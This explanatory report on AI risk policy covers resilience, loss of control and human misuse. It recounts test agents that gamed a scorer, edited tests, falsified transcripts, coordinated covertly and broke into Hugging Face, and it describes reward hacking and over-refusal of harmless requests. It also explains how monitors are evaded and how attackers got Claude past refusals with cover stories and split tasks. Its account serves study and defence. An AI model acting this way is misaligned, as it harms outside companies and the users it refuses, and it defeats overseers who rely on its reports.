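Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI model often lacks the information to determine whether it is helping a criminal. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or for phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages, and only the attacker knows the whole plan. Partly for this reason, they want the main defences placed "downstream", at the point of attack. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against a phishing message whoever wrote it. They expect the same defences to protect against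 a misaligned system, since a network that keeps out criminals should also be harder for a runaway agent to enter.

They also doubt that anyone can estimate the risks well enough to target them. Insurers can predict car accidents from past ones, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. On this view, nobody could estimate the hospital's shares of 3, 1 and 1, and policymakers should choose measures that help even if their assumptions are wrong. The doubt is more convincing for catastrophes than for ordinary crime, because police and insurers have years of experience with ransom attacks on hospitals and know something about who carries them out.

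In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Thompson had argued that AI creates dangers unknown even to its developers, and that these justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. They replied that such limits gain little time, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. They cited internet worms as a precedent, which defenders countered with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. They named hospitals among the places that now need such help. They acknowledged that governments have invested little in resilience, and suspected the reason is that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a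 few companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has limits, some of which they state themselves. Their 2025 essay excludes military AI, so it offers no advice about autonomous weapons. They also concede that some ways of building resilience, such as releasing open models and promoting competition between developers, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend these measures cautiously and want governments to stay ready to change course. But a government can't judge how cautious to be without a view on how much of the danger comes from criminals and how much from AI systems themselves, so the source of the risk still matters to its decision.

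Loss of control may also call for a kind of resilience that misuse does not. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers emergencies in which a government might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. Leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that would itself do great harm, so the paper recommends preparing society to get through one. For example, a hospital that moved its records to a distant data centre might be well protected against an extortion gang but unable to function if the authorities shut the data centre down.

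Other resilience measures depend more on the type of damage than on its source. Bengio and colleagues cite screening orders for synthetic DNA, response plans for cyberattacks and media literacy programmes for fake content. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring resilience, suggests stockpiles of medical supplies as an indicator for chemical and biological attacks. None of these measures defends against everything, but a DNA supplier that checks its orders could stop both a terrorist and an AI agent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor against anyone who would sort risks by source alone.

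Little is known about how well resilience works, and the 50% figure in the hospital example is not based on such evidence. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested" and treat resilience as a further layer of defence alongside technical safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends resilience especially where prevention is difficult, and combines it with earlier measures chosen separately for biological, chemical and cyber threats and for deepfakes.

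Resilience also leaves open who should pay. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that their approach imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody has to buy the hospital's generators. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also argues for resilience, but says that people and institutions remain responsible for what they delegate to AI. The generators will work whatever caused the emergency, but a court deciding who owes the hospital compensation needs to know the cause.

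### Following the path from source to harm

Pathway modelling is one way to choose between measures aimed at a risk's source and general ones. An analyst sets out, step by step, how a danger could lead to damage, then looks for places to interrupt that process. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applied the method to six catastrophic risks, tracing each from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. In the biological case, the hazard is an AI tool that can help to design organisms, the event is the release of a dangerous organism, and the consequence is mass illness and death. A government could act early by limiting what the tool can do, or late by preparing for a pandemic.

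The most useful point at which to act depends on how the harm would come about. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, Chin places the measures mainly at the start, such as halting development when models come close to automating AI research, because little would help later. For a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more work until they depend on AI systems, he expects that governments would have to act late, because the hazard is a generally capable AI, which most people want. Governments would then manage how society adopts it and make sure that people's needs are met.

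Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions and matches measures to them. Two of these, intent and entity, resemble the factors in the MIT taxonomy. For intentional harm he lists identity checks on customers and stronger security for models, and for unintentional harm better accountability and analysis of past failures. The other five dimensions are:

- whether the system succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful;
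- whether one agent or several caused the harm;
- whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on one another;
- whether the damage spreads to outsiders;
- whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Either a person or an AI system could carry out a cyberattack, so cyberattacks have no fixed category when risks are sorted by entity. Chin makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, which people or AI systems might misuse.

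Tracing each path to harm at the hospital shows why some measures cover several sources of risk. The gang's path begins when it obtains a model, and the agent's begins when a company gives it a job. Both then pass through the hospital's network, so a well-defended network can stop either. The drone's path bypasses the network and meets the others only at the end, when the staff can no longer treat patients. User screening affects only the gang because it acts before any of the paths meet. Since all three end with patients going untreated, an agreement to move them to another hospital helps in every case.

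Chin models one scenario for each risk and does not estimate how likely each path is. The hospital could therefore use his method to learn what each measure would cover, but not whether criminals account for 3 or 4 points of its risk.

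## What is loss of control, and how is it addressed?

Whether an incident involving an AI agent counts as loss of control depends on how hard the agent is to stop and how much damage it does in the meantime. For example, an agent that wipes a hospital's records does harm, but its operator may be able to stop it within minutes.

### Degrees of lost control

The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" does not make clear whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but ruinous. The full definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report includes them, since it applies when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts this wording for emergency planning because it excludes less severe failures. The paper adds that an irreversible loss of control would not always mean extinction or even catastrophe, though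 people would have to live with the result indefinitely.

The EU's code of practice sets a lower bar for what counts as loss of control. It refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention cost or permanence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that a literal reading would cover a present-day agent that cheats on a test. They doubt that the drafters meant this, because the code also requires a significant effect on the EU market.

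Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They classified these 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | What it covers | Example |
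|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to stop | An agent told only to find the cheapest option buys it without asking |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is hard but possible to contain | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent damage | Human extinction |

Damage of $1 scores 0 on their scale and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. Bounded loss of control begins at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. That figure is a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

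Stix and colleagues class eight of 12 scenarios as bounded loss of control. In one of these, "CyberChain Reaction" by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. The AI system resists removal, but people take the systems offline and eventually recover. The other four scenarios end in human extinction, so they are classed as strict and score 100. The least costly of the 12, at $30 billion, still scores about 71 by the same formula. None of the 12 resembles the 2025 deletion of a company database, which Stix and colleagues count as a deviation.

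Few scenarios include an estimate of how long recovery would take, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. This is a weakness, because their graph has no place for harm that costs little but persists. The online shop's agent that kept copying itself onto other companies' servers might be impossible to remove and still cost far less than $1.4 billion. That cost would make it a deviation, a category meant for events that are easy to stop.

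### Evading control and giving it away

People can also lose control of a system that never disobeys. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes under loss of control both AI systems that actively undermine control and people who passively cede it. An electricity company, for example, might let an AI system balance its grid. At first an engineer approves every decision. Later the engineer only reads a weekly summary, and after ten years nobody at the company remembers how to run the grid by hand. The company could still switch the system off, but doing so would cause a blackout.

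This company would have needed to keep its engineers in practice and rehearse running the grid manually. Monitoring the system for disobedience would not help, because the system is not disobeying. Stix and colleagues leave such gradual disempowerment out of their scoring because it is so uncertain, but they warn that any loss of control can develop gradually and unnoticed, and that people may be unable to say when it happened.

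The Singapore Consensus adds that someone could deliberately release a highly independent system. Measures against misuse also apply in that case, because the harm begins with a person's decision. Most technical work on loss of control concerns the active kind, in which a system's own behaviour prevents the people in charge from controlling it.

### Why would a system evade control?

Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they train it on something they can measure, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. A scorer grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make whatever led to a high grade more likely. No separate step in this process checks whether the model did what the developer intended.

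Suppose an agent trains on 100 programming tasks, 30 of which contain a mistake that makes them impossible. An honest agent can score at most 70. An agent that discovers how to edit the tests can score 100, so training on the score alone reinforces the editing. The developer wanted working code, but the agent has learnt to make the tests pass. On the other 70 tasks, both aims can produce the same behaviour, so the developer may not notice the misalignment for a long time.

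A model can also learn the wrong thing even when it is graded correctly. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Greater ability makes the mismatch more harmful. A weak agent that pursues test scores may never find the file containing the tests. A stronger agent edits the file, and an even stronger one might break into the server that stores the grades. If an engineer would undo the change, the agent also helps its score by hiding it. The agent then has a reason to avoid human control even though nobody trained it to resist people, which is the danger Bostrom and Russell described.

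Mild versions of this behaviour already occur. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. It has recorded models going outside the permitted scope or taking forbidden actions without being prompted to cheat.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

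The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, with its filters against hacking switched off for the test.

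ExploitGym included some impossible tasks by mistake. In an estimated 30% to 40% of its programs, the specified flaw offered no way to reach the flag. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and many turned to Artifactory, an internal store from which they could install software. Artifactory did not separate its users, so when an agent created a folder there, every other agent could read the folder's name.

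On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help in a folder name. Other agents found the message and replied the same way. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer and received full marks without attacking anything. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

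One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the programs with easier versions, and others worked on altering the records of their own actions or tampering with the scoring. Several agents with little budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results could help the group.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset designed to make the company's server return unrelated files, and that afternoon another agent became able to run its own code on the servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message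 board for at least four hours.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one agent called the activity malicious and did not take part.

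Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had an earlier warning on 4 July, when agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, and within three days it had paused some tests, dealt with a weakness that had given agents administrator access, and started again with an empty copy of Artifactory. The new copy still let agents leave messages for one another.

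METR's account is limited to dates set by OpenAI, which left out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training. There was so much text that METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. When the findings appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a commenter objected that an investigation is not independent if the company can redact the report and refuse access next time. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and said it had disclosed any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The number of agents and the course of the attack are better established than the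 motive, because they depend less on interpreting what the agents wrote.

The attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation by the standard of Stix and colleagues, because the company could end it by cutting off access. The Singapore Consensus finds evidence that today's systems have some of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not that they could cause complete loss of control. The July agents used several of those abilities together against a real company, including secret communication and tampering with records.

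### What can developers and governments do?

**Alignment training** tries to remove the cause by rewarding the behaviour developers want. It can make misbehaviour rarer, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that developers can't yet guarantee a system will always behave as intended. Good behaviour during training may not carry over to real use, and a habit useful in one setting can do harm in another. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board.

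Punishing bad behaviour in training can also backfire. If a developer penalises an agent whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, but still rewards the high score that cheating brings, the agent's best strategy is to cheat without writing about it. The developer would then see fewer signs of cheating even though the problem remained.

**Testing before release** can reveal a model's dangerous abilities and bad behaviour while few people have access to it. The results are less reliable when the model recognises that it is being tested, because it could pass by behaving well only during the test. AISI reported in May 2026 that frontier models were increasingly able to recognise tests. Testing before release also reveals little about models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the July attack.

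Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened limits on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic and other developers also had incidents during cybersecurity tests that year.

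**Monitoring** can catch a misaligned system as it misbehaves. A second AI model typically reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and blocks a harmful step or alerts a person. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) says current models offer an unusual opportunity because they reason in human language, which a monitor can check for an intention to misbehave. The paper also warns that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

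That opportunity is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December 2026 report for AISI, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at leaving something out of it when told to. In simulated tests, recent models also escaped more often from weakly protected environments without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful. The tests of omitted reasoning explicitly told models to leave things out, so they do not show how often models do so in ordinary use.

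The July agents falsified the transcripts that such monitors read. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined contained commands falsified this way. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials meant to deceive the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but a falsified transcript would also mislead a human investigator.

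Large numbers of agents are also difficult to oversee. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that coordination between agents may not be visible in any single transcript. An employee responsible for hundreds of agents would read summaries written by other models, and these might describe the agents too favourably. A developer would need to monitor communication between agents as well as each agent's work.

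**The ability to stop a system** limits the damage when training, testing and monitoring have failed. Hugging Face could revoke credentials, and OpenAI later deactivated its research model. Stix and colleagues recommend preparing for this before a system goes into use. They would keep AI out of some high-stakes settings, give each agent only the tools its job requires and restrict how it uses them. These measures work even when nobody knows what the agent has learnt to pursue. They can therefore also limit the damage from an ordinary malfunction, which Stix and colleagues think could cause loss of control even if researchers solved alignment.

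It is hard to restrict permissions without also blocking useful work. The July agents created their message board using only the permissions for installing software, which they needed for their assigned work. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to give each agent its own separate store. An off switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. In the CyberChain Reaction scenario, the administrators know, but the AI system has already locked them out.

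**Incident reports** help developers learn from failures. After the break-in, METR proposed that AI companies log such events systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The investigators would ask what drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced it. Without those answers, a company may fix the security hole its agents used but not their tendency to look for others.

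Reports come too late to help the first victim. Where no law requires them, they depend on a company's willingness to share its records. They are also expensive. METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credit to study roughly one week of activity.

**Slowing development** gives people time to improve all the other measures. AISI did this on a small scale when it used its pause to make its tests safer. An industry-wide slowdown would be much harder to arrange, because a company that stops alone may lose ground to its competitors, and a government may fear losing ground to its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to limits on releases also applies, because open-weight models would catch up within months unless their developers slowed down too. Even if a slowdown were arranged, a year's delay with no progress on alignment or monitoring would leave the same problem for the following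 year.

### Why threats do little

Nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent, and it may stop running within days whatever it does. In July, some agents knowingly gave up their chance of success because another agent told them the group would benefit.

The agents believed that a scorer would disqualify them for cheating, the closest thing in the incident to a fear of punishment. Instead of stopping, they looked for ways to hide the evidence, and the attack on Hugging Face was part of that search. When a penalty depends on detection, a capable system can learn to avoid being caught.

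The prospect of fines or lawsuits may make a developer more careful beforehand, but it has no effect on an agent that is already running. OpenAI could not have responded to any threat on 11 July, because it did not know what its agents were doing.

### How likely is it?

Experts disagree about whether events like the July attack are early signs of something much worse. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's report of the event, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), attributes the risk to the mechanism described above, in which training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid foundations for modern AI, said at the same event that superintelligence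 was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

One of the METR investigators was also alarmed and, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

Others mainly blame a badly designed test. A LessWrong commenter argued that impossible tasks reliably make agents cheat, that ExploitGym also primed them to think about hacking, and that developers should stop using it. METR partly agrees, since it found that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI concentrated on practical repairs. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its findings and suggest changes to technology, policies and procedures. The LessWrong post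 *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticised the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

The test's defects help explain why the agents began to cheat, but they explain less well why hundreds of them went on to attack an outside company after writing that it was wrong to do so. Developers can remove impossible tasks from a test, but customers will keep giving agents jobs that turn out to be impossible, and nobody can screen out all of those in advance. The agents were skilled at breaking into systems but had poor judgement, and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Their poor judgement is some comfort for now, though better models may not make the same mistake.

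Other sceptics expect slower progress. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If Erdil is right, developers have more time to improve their methods than Christiano fears. But these forecasts do not address whether people could control such AI. A 20% chance of it arriving within little more than two years would also be high enough to justify preparing.

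Researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving the same model a version of ExploitGym in which every task is possible and checking whether its agents still leave their assigned scope. If the agents stayed within it, the case for blaming the test would be much stronger. METR could not try this with the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

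## What is human misuse, and how is it addressed?

In a case of misuse, a person picks the victim and an AI model supplies some of the skill, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents picked the victim themselves. A government can therefore try to stop the person as well as the model, and the measures that work depend partly on who that person is.

### Who misuses AI?

Writers disagree about whether human misuse includes misuse by governments. Chan considers only non-state actors, the group that American officials also stressed before the Beijing summit. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, includes any catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, even a war or a dictatorship. The narrower definition suits talks between rival governments, but it leaves out the best-known hacking campaign run with AI, which Anthropic attributed to a group sponsored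 by the Chinese state.

A person acting alone may be driven by a grievance or an ideology and have little more than a laptop and some savings. Criminal gangs want money, can hire specialists and will drop a method that loses money. Terrorists want to kill people or spread fear, and some are willing to go to prison or die to do it. States seek secrets or military advantage, and they have laboratories, trained staff and time.

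According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can turn the same information into a working operation because they pool skills and equipment. Insiders, such as laboratory employees, are a separate problem because they may already have the access other attackers need.

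States may gain least from AI in relative terms because they already employ experts, but a small relative improvement can matter more to them. If AI raised a loner's chance of building a weapon from 0.1% to 0.3% and a state programme's chance from 50% to 60%, the loner's chance would triple but rise by only 0.2 percentage points, while the state's would rise by 10.

### How uplift works

Uplift, the added ability to do harm that AI gives a person, increases the number of attacks that succeed. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack each year, each with a 1% chance of success. On average, 10 succeed. If AI raises that chance to 3%, the average rises to 30.

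The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success, so tripling the attempts does as much damage as tripling the chance.

| What AI changes | Attempts | Average chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Each attacker's chance triples | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Three times as many people try | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
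| Both | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |
| The original attackers' chance triples, and 4,000 beginners join with a 0.5% chance each | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |

In the last case, the average chance of success is the same as before AI because the beginners lower it. An official who looked only at the success rate would miss that five times as many attacks succeed.

Few people attempt the worst attacks, such as the release of a deadly virus, but a single success could be a catastrophe. If 10 people try and each has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 10%. At 3% each, it is about 26%. Experiments can estimate how much AI changes a person's chance of success, but not how many people will try.

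### What have trials in biology found?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with potentially dangerous laboratory skills. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

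Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for the trial to show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. The results are compatible with AI cutting the rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by combining the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It put the success rate for the core tasks with AI at about 1.3 times the rate without it, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.4. In the invented example, 10 successes without AI would become about 13 with it, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 24. The AI users also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more AI users than non-users completed the step. Even so, the AI users' belief that the chatbots were helping fell over the eight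 weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 beginners. Ten with no scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that AI made beginners 4.16 times as accurate. It also lists a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times and a laboratory test with only eight participants that found no uplift.

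One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from laboratory work and that nobody can fully write down. But bad advice also held participants back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the harder tasks. The original coding suggested that 56 AI users had chosen the right materials and that 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, which raises the rate to as much as 41%. Many of the others had failed at a step that needed no manual skill, and chatbots had often given wrong advice.

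Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 trial probably understates how much current models can help a beginner. But better advice may not lead to many more successes, and only another laboratory trial could measure its effect.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn biosecurity specialists against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial gives them some support, since about one in 15 beginners completed the core tasks without AI. But those beginners had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

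### Hacking campaigns run with AI

Hackers have already used AI in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions, while Anthropic's model Claude did most of the hacking. They got Claude to help by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually.

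Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, also cites reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Such cases are probably undercounted. Anthropic could study the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service, but a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no records with the developer.

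Booz Allen treats the Hugging Face break-in as the next step after the 2025 campaign, which is reasonable as a measure of what AI can do. But the two attacks call for different responses, because a government could have pursued the spies behind the campaign, while nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face.

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

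AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. AISI reported the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
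|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models worked without human help and built or repaired some of their own tools.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users would face. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has bypassed those safeguards or has an equally capable model without any. For such an attacker, $168 is a very low price. A gang could afford to attack hundreds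 of companies and accept that most attempts would fail, so cheap hacking raises the number of attempts as well as the chance of success.

### Refusals and filters

To stop models from helping with misuse, developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. Many also add filters, which are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round these safeguards.

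Models have quickly become better at refusing harmful requests. In OpenAI's own tests with hacking jailbreaks, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts would be 59%. With the older model, success would be almost certain. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because similar ones tend to fail for the same reason, and a user who keeps trying may attract attention. Developers therefore need to watch for repeated attempts as well as judge each request.

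Stricter refusals also turn away honest users. The company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, which means it failed to comply with nearly one harmless request in five. Reflection could make Beam block more harmful requests if it accepted more refusals of harmless ones, or the reverse, but reducing both errors requires a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

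Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a better model would often lack the information it needs to tell whether a request is harmful. Spies can also disguise their requests, as they did in the 2025 campaign, so developers look at the user as well as the request.

### Identity checks and limited access

A developer can ask for proof of identity before it unlocks the riskiest abilities. A hospital's security team could show it works for the hospital and get detailed help testing the hospital's network, while an anonymous user would get a general answer. Similarly, OpenAI's model refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher risk, and the company's monitoring of those accounts uses more context.

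These checks make misuse harder and can reduce attempts, since some people will not risk giving their names. They are less effective against an insider, whose identity is genuine, or a state that can set up a convincing front company. They may also shut out honest researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

Attackers can also move to whichever developer checks least, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". If nine developers check their users and a tenth with an equally capable model does not, a determined attacker can use the tenth. Rules that apply to all developers would therefore achieve more than strict rules at a single company.

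### Staged release

Developers can also release a model in stages, first to testers and defenders and later to everyone. Testers look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, while defenders use the model to repair their systems before attackers get it.

The stages can be short. According to Constantin, AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days in mid-November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for hacking, the level above "High". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. OpenAI released the model anyway, so preventing misuse now depends heavily on the model's refusals, filters and account checks.

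A delay helps only if defenders use it. Six months of early access does not help a hospital whose staff have no time to install updates.

### Screening DNA orders and patching software

Other measures work even after an attacker has got what they want from a model. Building a biological weapon also takes physical materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Michael O'Hanlon, in a reply to Chan published in the same Brookings collection, supports screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA. Screening works whether the idea came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, but an attacker could look for a supplier that does not screen, and a list of known sequences may miss a new design.

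In cybersecurity, the equivalent measure is patching, or repairing software flaws before attackers can exploit them. AI helps with this too. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026 by Britain's science department and National Cyber Security Centre, describes weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to find and repair flaws in government code.

But a patch can also help attackers. When developers publish one before users receive the update, anyone can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published patches for the web browser Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Developers therefore need to deliver updates much sooner after publishing a patch.

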